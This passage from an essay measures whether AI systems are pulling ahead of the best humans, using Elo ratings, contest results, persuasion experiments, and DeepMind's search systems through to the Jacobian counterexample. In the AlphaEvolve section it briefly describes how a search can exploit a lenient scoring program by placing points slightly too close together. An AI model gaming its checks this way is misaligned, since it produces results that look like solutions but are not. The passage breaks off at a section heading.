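Training was worth more than 8 points, though. The longer limit added 6 points before the extra training and 24 afterwards. The additional 18 points required both the training and the longer limit, because the model had to learn how to use the longer limit. Ord described this pattern in the first reasoning models. We can count those 18 points as a gain from training if we want to know what training made possible, or as a gain from reasoning time if we want to know what the model costs to run, since the developer has to pay for the extra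 tokens on every answer.

The new base model may also change how much reinforcement learning improves the score, but the table can't show this because it has no row for the new base model with little reinforcement learning. If that version scored 70% with the longer limit, most of the final result would come from pretraining. If it scored 40%, the new base model would mainly have helped by making reinforcement learning more effective.

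### Which curves would favour each account

A curve that could favour one account over the other would plot results from a single base model with a fixed token limit, on a scale that has no maximum. The score could be the difficulty at which the model solves half of the problems, as long as researchers kept adding harder ones.

If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, the score on one attempt should climb towards the share of problems that the base model solves in many attempts, and level off near it. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the base model solved 69.1% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model solved only 28.3% on a single attempt. Further training could therefore have more than doubled the single-attempt score without adding any new ability. Once the score nears the base model's many-attempt level, more reinforcement learning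 on the same model should bring little improvement, and a better base model should raise that level.

Open-ended improvement would look more like Jones's results in Hex before perfect play. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would keep improving performance by a similar amount, even after the model had surpassed the best humans and what its base model could do in many attempts. The gains would also appear at a short token limit, because the model would have learned to recognize quickly what it once had to work out at length. Scaling could still become too expensive to continue for long, as Ord argues, but the critics who expect training only to elicit abilities the base model already has would be wrong.

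OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 come closest among the public evidence. They probably avoid the problem of a changing base model, since o3's pretraining loss was about the same as GPT-4o's. But the models could reason for longer as training went on, and AIME, a competition for school students, has a maximum score. Both accounts predict the rise in AIME scores from 26% to 88%.

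## Measuring the gap over the best humans

To tell whether models are pulling away from the best humans, we need a scale that measures both and still works after models surpass people. Board games have such a scale, the Elo rating.

### The Elo formula and the value of one victory

If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the Elo system predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

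expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 0 points gives an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

We can also calculate the lead d from an average score s, using d = 400 log₁₀(s/(1 − s)). AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 result against AlphaGo Master gives 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 363 points. The tournament ratings put the lead at 327 points, which predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, so luck can easily account for the difference. The formula divides by zero for a 100–0 result, so we can measure the lead this way only if the weaker player wins some games.

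A single victory is weak evidence of a lead, since a player rated 500 points lower still wins about one game in 20. If a system wins ten contests out of ten against the same rival, we can be 95% confident that its lead is at least about 180 points. A hundred wins out of a hundred raise that to about 600. Many of the best-known contests that language models enter are held only once a year, so establishing a large lead by counting wins will take a long time.

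### How game programs pulled away

The first victories over human champions were fairly narrow. Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, and AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol to 241. A somewhat stronger human could have reversed either result. But AlphaGo's rating rose by 1,119 points in the ten months between the Lee and Master versions, and AlphaGo Zero's rating was higher still.

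DeepMind couldn't have measured the whole rise with human opponents. The formula predicts that even the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol would win only about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero. So DeepMind played its programs against one another, which works because the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 8 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, we expect A to beat C at about 80 to 1, even if C never wins a game against A.

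Chess programs also kept improving long after people could seriously compete with them. AlphaZero's score in 1,000 games against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 52 rating points over a program that was already far better than any human. Computer rating lists now put the best engines above 3,500, while the highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The exact gap is uncertain because the engines on those lists play each other rather than people.

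An exam could have missed this progress, because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero might both have got full marks.

### Tests with a maximum score

Most tests of language models are exams of this kind, which are the weakest measure of a gap. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) describes how quickly models approached the top score on one of them. In December 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems with exact numerical answers. The best models at the time solved about 2%. Mathematicians then wrote a harder set called Tier 4. Scores on it rose from close to zero in April 2025 to about 10% that October and 90% by the summer of 2026.

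OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments. The paper describes such scores as the most these tests can measure.

Test designers can put off that limit by making the task harder. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs in six months, but only at the base difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions, so it can still distinguish between players who complete the same level. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Counting actions extends the scale, but only so far, because every level has a minimum number of actions.

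Many benchmarks also lack a good human score for comparison. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier AI, not against human performance. Epoch AI's capability index has no fixed maximum, but it has the same weakness. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores rank the models but don't show whether any of them is better than a leading programmer. Small differences between the scores may not last, since Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October puts Fable 5.1 at 166.

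### Contests with a fixed set of problems

Contests are better because people and models attempt the same new problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems, worth 42 points in total. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. Students have 4.5 hours per session, but Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the 2024 system needed two to three days of computation. In 2025, about 10% of the students won gold and five beat the AI with full marks, according to Dawn.

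Models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each scored 100% at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2026, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports. Seven of the 666 students did too, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. No future model can score higher, so the IMO can't measure a lead over the best contestants. It also doesn't compare models with the best mathematicians, because contestants must be under 20.

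At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams of three, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its Gemini model solved 10, enough for second place. OpenAI's one-problem lead over the St. Petersburg team came from combining two models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions. Teams that solve equally many problems are ranked by time, so the contest can only compare entrants that solve everything by their speed.

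There is no 2026 ICPC result yet. The Dubai Media Office first announced the finals for November 2026, but the ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the IOI in 2024 and came sixth in 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on a Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 contest, under the same time, internet and submission limits as the students. The best student scored 498.27, about 37 points less. Even a perfect score would have beaten that student by only about 102 points.

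This result also shows why we can't infer how a model surpassed humans from the size of its lead. The developers specialised the large Nemotron model for contests by training it to imitate worked solutions, many of them machine-written, without reinforcement learning at that stage. They trained a smaller model with both imitation and reinforcement learning, which together raised its score on the 2025 problems from 130 to 291. A program that had the model generate, test and refine many solutions then raised the score to 468, so the extra work at answering time added more points than the training had.

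In the algorithmic division of the 2026 AtCoder finals, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300. That is the widest margin in any of these contests, but the system solved all five problems, so it couldn't have scored higher on correctness. The margin is less informative than how difficult the problems were for the system. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said during the event that the system usually solved everything from earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour. This time it needed about three hours for the fourth problem and longer for the fifth. He added that six months earlier it couldn't have solved most of the set.

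| Contest | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO (42 points) | AI 28 | AI 35, best students 42 | AI 42, best students 42 |
| IOI (600 points) | AI just below bronze | AI sixth | AI 535.4, best student 498.27 |
| ICPC (12 problems in 2025) | – | AI 12, best team 11 | Postponed to April 2027 |
| AtCoder algorithmic final | – | No AI entry | AI 8,300, best human 4,300 |
| AtCoder heuristic final | – | AI second | AI first |

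Models matched or beat the best contestants in all five contests between 2025 and 2026. AI has not yet finished ahead two years in a row in any of them, and we would need at least that to see a lead growing. The problems also change every year, so an AI's margin could double because it improved or because the new problems suited it.

### Contests with open-ended scores

AtCoder's heuristic division has no score ceiling, because a better program always scores higher. *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* says that the final ranking uses different test inputs from the provisional one, so nobody can win by tuning a program to the visible tests.

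Percentage leads can't be compared from year to year, because the value of a point varies from problem to problem. In 2025 Przemysław Dębiak scored about 1.81 trillion points to the OpenAI model's 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5%. A lead of that size might represent an hour's work on one problem and a month's on another.

We can compare such results by how long people would need to catch up. If Dębiak's estimate of a few days rose to months and then years in later finals, the gap would clearly be growing. Measuring that time, rather than guessing it, would require letting people keep working until they caught up.

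We could also count how often the model finishes ahead of the best human across many contests and convert the share into Elo points. If it finished ahead in 15 of 20 contests, its estimated lead would be 400 × log₁₀(15/5), or about 191 points. This is feasible because AtCoder holds regular heuristic contests as well as the annual final. Between the 2025 and 2026 finals, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of the regular contests against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing power.

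### Problems nobody has solved

The best measure uses problems that no human has solved, because any solution goes beyond what people had achieved and there are always harder problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI brought together about 500 mathematicians and physicists in five cities to propose such problems for FrontierMath. The proposers and referees graded each problem in advance. Yang-Hui He reports that by autumn AI had solved or helped to solve ten of the 49 on the list.

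| Grade given in advance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

AI solved five of the ten alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. The joint solutions include the one solved breakthrough, on a method of proving numbers irrational, and the one solved major advance, a counterexample about committee elections.

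The share of problems solved doesn't fall steadily from the lowest grade to the highest. This may be chance, since there are so few problems. But the grades also rank problems by how much mathematicians would care about an answer, rather than how hard it is to find. A list for measuring the gap should also record how many experts have tried each problem and for how long.

It also needs a human score. If models solved ten problems in half a year and mathematicians working without AI would have solved one, the models would have a large lead in that period. Researchers could then test later models on the remaining problems, and new ones of similar difficulty, with the same budget. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the 49 problems show that AI has surpassed earlier human results on at least a few of them, but not how fast the lead is changing.

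First Proof's second round can't show that people are still ahead of language models. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Nature*) reports that the best system solved six of the ten problems and fell short of top mathematicians. But the mathematicians were guaranteed a score of ten, because each contributor supplied a problem they had already solved. No single mathematician had to attempt all ten in a day.

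### Persuasion and office work

Outside mathematics and code, the best-measured lead is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

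The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it by about 12.9. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average, and the estimate for the most persuasive of them was 4 points below it. The study is unusually relevant here because it compares AI with the best individuals as well as with an average expert. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

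The reason for the lead matters as much as its size. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. So the AI won by supplying more information in the same conversation, with little sign that it argued better word for word. That is still an advantage in a live chat, where a person can't write that fast. The canvassers and debaters also had to work by text, so we can't assume the same lead in person or on the phone.

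Epoch AI found contrary evidence when it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November update, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index.

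The standard here was competent professional work, well below the best any human could do, so people are still ahead on these tasks. The test covers one small organisation, whose own staff set the standard. But unlike most benchmarks, it requires models to gather the context themselves and produce something a colleague could use.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, likewise judges that Fable 5.2 often works at the level of a human expert but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A single average score would hide this. If a model were 600 points ahead of people at contest programming and 200 behind at planning research, a rise in its average wouldn't tell us whether it had caught up at planning research.

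### When the best humans use models too

All these comparisons assume that we know what the best humans can do, but the best humans increasingly work with models. ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a web service run as fast as possible, has never restricted AI. When it returned in 2026 for the first time since December 2024, coding agents had become common. One of the organisers, whywaita (2026), explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that they therefore put far more complications into the problem than in earlier years, trusting that teams would cope. A winning team's score from 2026 therefore doesn't show what humans can do without models, and it can't be compared with a score from 2024.

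The invented ratings below show how much depends on the choice of baseline.

| Year | Expert alone | Expert with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 3,050 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 2,850 | 3,220 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 2,880 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

The model's lead over the unaided expert grows from 100 points to 620. It starts 150 points behind the expert who uses the model and eventually catches up. The comparison with unaided experts is the right measure of a leap in results, because an expert's score with the model already includes the model's ability. Comparing the model with experts who use it shows whether people still add anything, and by the third year they add nothing.

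Even unaided people change after seeing what models do. Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo, partly by finding new moves of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to produce the same effect by letting 43 of their debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. If people learn a model's strategies, the gap will shrink, even though the model found them first.

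To keep a usable baseline, contest organisers could preserve a model from the last year in which unaided experts competed seriously, along with its software and computing budget. New models could then compete against the old one, as AlphaGo Zero played against the version that beat Lee Sedol, and the differences would add up to an estimated lead over people. Organisers could also rerun old open-ended problems, such as the one on which Dębiak scored 1.81 trillion. They would need models trained before the contestants' solutions became public, because a newer model might have been trained on the winning program.

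## Judging systems that search for programs and proofs

Google DeepMind has built several systems that search for programs or proofs and keep more of AlphaZero's design than a chatbot does. A neural network proposes candidates, an exact check scores them, and a search builds on the best ones. If that design produced AlphaZero's leap, these systems are a good place to look for another.

### FunSearch and the cap-set record

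To use FunSearch, introduced in December 2023, a person supplies a short program with one function left open and a second program that scores the result. A language model reads a few of the best functions found so far and writes a new one. FunSearch runs the new function and, if it works, stores it with its score for use in later prompts. It keeps several separate populations of functions and regularly replaces the worst populations, so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

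FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A grid with three positions in each of n dimensions has 3ⁿ points. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. FunSearch's open function gave each point a priority, and the fixed part of the program added points in that order, skipping any that completed a line. The score was the number of points collected. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, the largest cap set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that built one with 512.

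The size of the largest cap set grows with the dimension n roughly like cⁿ, and mathematicians want to know c. FunSearch raised the lower bound on c from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The upper bound of about 2.756 comes from the 2016 proof that Gowers uses as his standard for a really surprising method. FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the gap between the two bounds. People contributed to that gain by reading the winning programs, noticing a symmetry in the objects those programs built, and limiting later searches to objects with that symmetry.

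FunSearch never changed its language model's weights. It only stored better programs in a database, whereas AlphaZero trained its network on the results of its own search. FunSearch's record can count towards a leap in results, but it can't be evidence of a leap through training.

### AlphaEvolve and 4-by-4 matrices

AlphaEvolve surpassed FunSearch in May 2025. It runs a similar loop but uses stronger Gemini models to edit whole programs of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch worked on a single short function. It also needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

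AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that uses 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications, one fewer than the method taught in school. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. The saving compounds on larger matrices. A matrix with about a million rows has ten levels of 4-by-4 blocks, and (48/49)¹⁰ is about 0.81, so the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

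AlphaEvolve found those 48 multiplications by improving a search program. Mathematicians had long ago restated the task as splitting a three-dimensional table of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible, with one multiplication per piece. DeepMind supplied a program that looked for such splittings by making small numerical adjustments, and AlphaEvolve rewrote that program until it found splittings with fewer pieces. People therefore provided the formulation, a working search program and the score.

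The record also depends on what a method may assume about the matrix entries. In 1970 Abraham Waksman published a method for 4-by-4 matrices that needs 46 multiplications, but it relies on ab being equal to ba. That holds for ordinary numbers but not for blocks, so Waksman's method can't be applied level by level as Strassen's can. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method that does work on blocks and needs 47 multiplications, but it is valid only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Specialists therefore had reason to suspect that 49 could be beaten in other kinds of arithmetic too.

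DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. DeepMind reported results for the whole list, which is much more informative than reporting only the successes. But the matches are weak evidence of discovery, because Gemini's training data may have included descriptions of the best known constructions.

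### Is a new record a Move 37?

Hassabis writes that AlphaEvolve "had its own Move 37 moment" when it found the new way to multiply matrices. The original Move 37 also came from searching a space that people had defined, through the rules of Go. So the common objection that people defined the space AlphaEvolve searched and the score it maximised isn't enough to reject the comparison.

A better reason to doubt the comparison is that AlphaEvolve could run each candidate program and immediately count the multiplications it saved, whereas AlphaGo had to choose Move 37 long before anyone could see that it was good. AlphaEvolve needed good proposals, but it didn't need to recognise the value of something that looked bad.

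Move 37 also belonged to a way of playing that professionals could study and adapt, whereas a list of 48 products is harder to learn from. Within weeks, mathematicians had a version that avoids complex numbers, but it improved the same construction and did not lead to a new method.

Someone also has to write the scoring program, and a search may exploit its flaws. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible at least a certain distance apart, and the scoring program tolerates small rounding errors. A strong search may then score well by placing some points slightly too close together, which doesn't solve the geometric problem. Go doesn't have this difficulty because winning is the whole aim of the game.

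The 48-multiplication method is new, as Karpathy's definition of a Move 37 requires. I think it fits the other parts of his definition, surprise and hidden brilliance, poorly and is more accurately described as "a very good search." Hassabis sets a standard for true invention that Move 37 doesn't meet. He thinks it would require inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go, as well as finding a new strategy within one.

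### AlphaGeometry's machine-made examples

Systems that search for proofs don't need anyone to design a new score for each problem, because a proof is either complete or not. AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, searched for proofs of Olympiad geometry problems. These problems often become routine once someone draws an extra point or line. AlphaGeometry's language model proposed these additions, and a separate program used fixed rules to deduce everything that followed. If the deductions didn't complete the proof, the model proposed another addition.

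DeepMind trained the model without human proofs. A program drew random diagrams, derived facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof had used. When a proof used a point that the fact's statement didn't need, that point became an example of a helpful addition. This produced about 100 million training examples. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems, close to the 25.9 an average gold medallist would have solved.

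AlphaGeometry learned by imitating machine-made examples, with no reinforcement learning. AlphaZero also did without human examples, but it learned by trial and error, so a system can have the first of these features without the second.

### AlphaProof's training loop

AlphaProof shares the most parts with AlphaZero. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) names AlphaZero as the system's inspiration.

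DeepMind first trained a network of about 3 billion weights on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. At this stage the network resembled AlphaGo's first policy network.

AlphaProof then needs problems to practise on. Few mathematical problems are written in Lean, so DeepMind trained a language model to translate them from everyday mathematical language. The model turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, a figure that Nature Asia (2025) also gives. Many of the translations don't match the original problem, but they can still be used for practice because they are precise statements whose proofs Lean can check. If a statement is false, AlphaProof can try to disprove it instead.

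For example, AlphaProof might be given the claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². Lean displays the claim as a goal. AlphaProof's network proposes several tactics, commands that each perform a step of a proof, and Lean rejects any that don't work. One valid tactic is induction, which replaces the goal with two smaller ones, to prove the claim for the starting value and to prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The search then tries tactics on each of these goals, using the network's suggestions and its estimate of how many steps remain.

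In chess, a player needs only one good move in each position, but induction creates two goals, and both must be proved. AlphaProof therefore has to judge a position by its hardest remaining goal, because a single impossible goal means the proof can't be completed from that position, even if ten others are easy.

When the search completes a proof or disproof, training makes the successful tactics more likely and corrects the estimates of how many steps remained. Each tactic carries a small penalty, so shorter proofs receive a higher reward. The search then runs again on the collection of statements with the improved network and can settle some that were out of reach before. A scheduler selects which statements to attempt and sets how much computing time each gets.

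### Training on variants of one hard problem

AlphaProof continues to train while it tries to solve the hardest problems. A language model writes variants of each problem, such as special cases, weaker claims and generalisations, so that AlphaProof has something easier to learn from. Hubert and colleagues report using millions of variants for a hard problem.

Suppose the problem is to find every function f that satisfies some equation. One variant might assume that f is increasing, another might cover only whole numbers, and a third might ask for a proof that f(0) = 0. If AlphaProof solves the third once in 100 attempts and the original once in ten million, it can practise on the third until it succeeds reliably. That practice may make the second variant solvable, then the first, and eventually the original. Sun and colleagues overcame the same scarcity of successes in their robot-sorting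 puzzles by giving partial credit, but people had to design that credit.

This is the closest thing in this section to self-play, because the system sets itself tasks related to the one it has to solve. But these variants may not get harder as smoothly as an opponent in self-play does. Many may be trivial and many others as hard as the original, with few in between.

| Part of the loop | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
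|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Random weights | Trained on text, code and human Lean proofs |
| Position | The board | The goals still to prove |
| Possible moves | A fixed list of legal moves | Any Lean tactic the network can write |
| What the value estimates | The result of the game | The number of steps left |
| Source of practice | Games against itself | About 80 million statements translated from human problems |
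| How practice gets harder | The opponent improves | More statements come within reach, and variants help with the hardest |
| Final score | Win, draw or loss | Lean accepts or rejects the proof |
| Extra effort on a hard case | More search | More search and more training |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they solved four of the six problems, Google DeepMind (2024) announced. General language models writing in ordinary prose have since done better.

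AlphaProof is stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, because its own search found most of the Lean proofs it learned from. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve passed human records, but without any learning by their language models. AlphaProof is still weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero. People wrote the original problems, and the network's training text probably included ordinary solutions to many of them. The best students also still did better than AlphaProof in 2024.

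### Formal proof search in 2026

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) traces a line of systems from AlphaGo through AlphaProof to its successor, AlphaProof Nexus. By 2026, systems in this line were proving conjectures that nobody had settled. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in 1976 that a solver needs only a way to generate candidates and a test that recognises a solution. He also thought that rules of thumb people can state would guide the search. Chuma and colleagues think these systems support his first claim but not the second, because whatever guides the search is hidden in the network's weights.

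They conclude that Lean can certify the result of a search without showing why the system chose one path over another. Two of the four authors work for a company that sells memory hardware for the kind of traceable reasoning they recommend, so their recommendation deserves more caution than their criticism of Lean. That criticism matters for the tests here because a Lean certificate doesn't show whether the system found a new strategy or tried an old one in a great many places. It does establish that a result is correct, which for an open conjecture is enough to show that the result goes beyond what people had proved.

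Formal checking has also moved later in the process. AlphaProof consulted Lean at every step. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search by a general model that was attempting the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote an argument in ordinary mathematics for a weaker result, and a Lean version followed. Of the about 60 copies of the model that took part, two developed the main ideas, 13 checked arguments, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. This is still a search with proposals and checks, but during most of it the checks were done by other copies of the model rather than by an exact rule.

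Another 2026 case tested whether such a system needs a published answer. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes how Ronnie Cheng finished a paper on matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and gave the problem to an AI system called Danus before releasing the paper. Danus solved it with a proof equivalent to Cheng's. Weinreich opposes all use of AI in mathematics, so he has no motive to exaggerate what it can do. The result suggests that Danus could do research at the level of a typical specialist paper, but not that it could go beyond the specialist, since the two proofs were equivalent.

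### Who found the Jacobian counterexample?

The most striking construction of 2026 came from a general model and concerned the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. A polynomial map computes each coordinate of a new point from the old coordinates with a polynomial, such as y + 3xz. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, nearby points go to different places, so the map can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

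On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

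Anyone can check the counterexample with a page of algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. Anthropic says the prompt included the same kind of encouragement it used in the Riemann attempt, where most of the human input was variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

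People chose the problem and encouraged Claude to persist, and Claude produced the map. We can't tell from the announcement whether Claude reasoned its way to the map, wrote programs that searched for it, or did both. If the encouragement mattered, it was a form of elicitation, but we can't infer from that whether Claude's ability came from text or from reinforcement learning.

### Could a search have found it?

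Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes that the bare formula looks like "a massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and the 1,329 other than the constant term must all be zero. A polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the counterexample.

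The map has three such polynomials, so it has 360 coefficients in all, still far too few for the number of conditions. Using the components' actual degrees of 7, 6 and 4 reduces the count to 679 conditions on 239 coefficients, but a random search would still have no realistic chance.

The search would be much smaller if it began with the right restriction. If we divide x by a number t, multiply y by t and multiply z by t², the map's three coordinates change by factors of t², t and 1/t. A solver that looked only for maps with this symmetry and these degrees would have just 20 coefficients to find, and the determinant would have to satisfy at most 23 conditions. Computer algebra might be able to solve a system of that size, although many of the solutions would be ordinary maps that can be undone.

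Tao's count therefore rules out a blind search but not a guided one. The difficult part may have been choosing where to search, as with the unit distance proof. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude used this symmetry.

### Tao's explanation of the miracle

Tao rebuilt the example from familiar operations. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three could have been L. Three different pairs (L, Q) therefore give the same cubic, which explains why the counterexample sends three points to the same point.

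Rescaling L and Q in opposite directions doesn't change their product, so Tao removes this freedom by fixing a quantity called the resultant at 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so fixing it at 1 keeps the root of L apart from the roots of Q. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and we can still tell which one belonged to L. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, and a counterexample must have both properties.

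The remaining obstacle is that the pairs with resultant 1 form a curved four-dimensional space, while the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice by imposing one linear condition on the cubic. Up to symmetry there are three types of slice, and exactly one is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

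Seen this way, the set of hints looks fairly short. An expert would need to know that the conjecture is false in three dimensions, that multiplying polynomials gives a map of the right kind, and which slice to take. The first hint would have surprised specialists less than the corresponding one for the unit distance problem. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a book on the conjecture, suggested in 1997 that it might be true in two dimensions and false in general, and at least two other specialists later did too. But they had decades to look for a counterexample and didn't find one, and the explanation came only after the formula.

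### Whether other mathematicians used it

Other mathematicians have built on the counterexample, which is the test that takes longest to apply. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) records that an infinite family of further examples appeared the next day. Within four days, David Speyer published a geometric explanation in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Gao used the construction to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two that send as many points as desired to the same place. He credits himself with the main idea and Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs and writing. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) followed in September.

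Weinreich counts tens of sequel papers within a week, but many had heavy help from AI, which he takes as a sign of trouble. He also describes Tao's post as a report of thoughts generated by AI, but Tao disclosed only that he used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and to confirm several calculations.

This burst of activity seems unusual. Chuma and colleagues cite Tao's observation that AI solutions now tend to lead to fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than human ones, partly because the people who prompted the model can't answer questions about the result. The Jacobian map was short enough for others to analyze without its finder's help. They could do much less with a proof of several hundred pages, even if Lean had accepted every line.

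The counterexample is better evidence for a leap in results than the records set by FunSearch or AlphaEvolve. Specialists had wanted an answer for 87 years, nobody had supplied a score that rose as the search got closer to one, and the construction quickly led to others. But it is still a construction, the kind of result that Gangloff and Gowers expect models to be good at. A transcript of Claude's session would show whether Claude relied on a large search or a well-chosen idea, and running the same prompts on the base model would show whether the result depended on reinforcement learning.

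## Judging results released in bulk

One success, such as the Jacobian counterexample, doesn't show how often the model fails. To work out a success rate, we need to know how many problems the model attempted. OpenAI gave that number approximately when it released 372 results in October 2026. That release is therefore much better evidence of how often a model solves open problems than the ten results OpenAI announced in August.

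### Ten results in August

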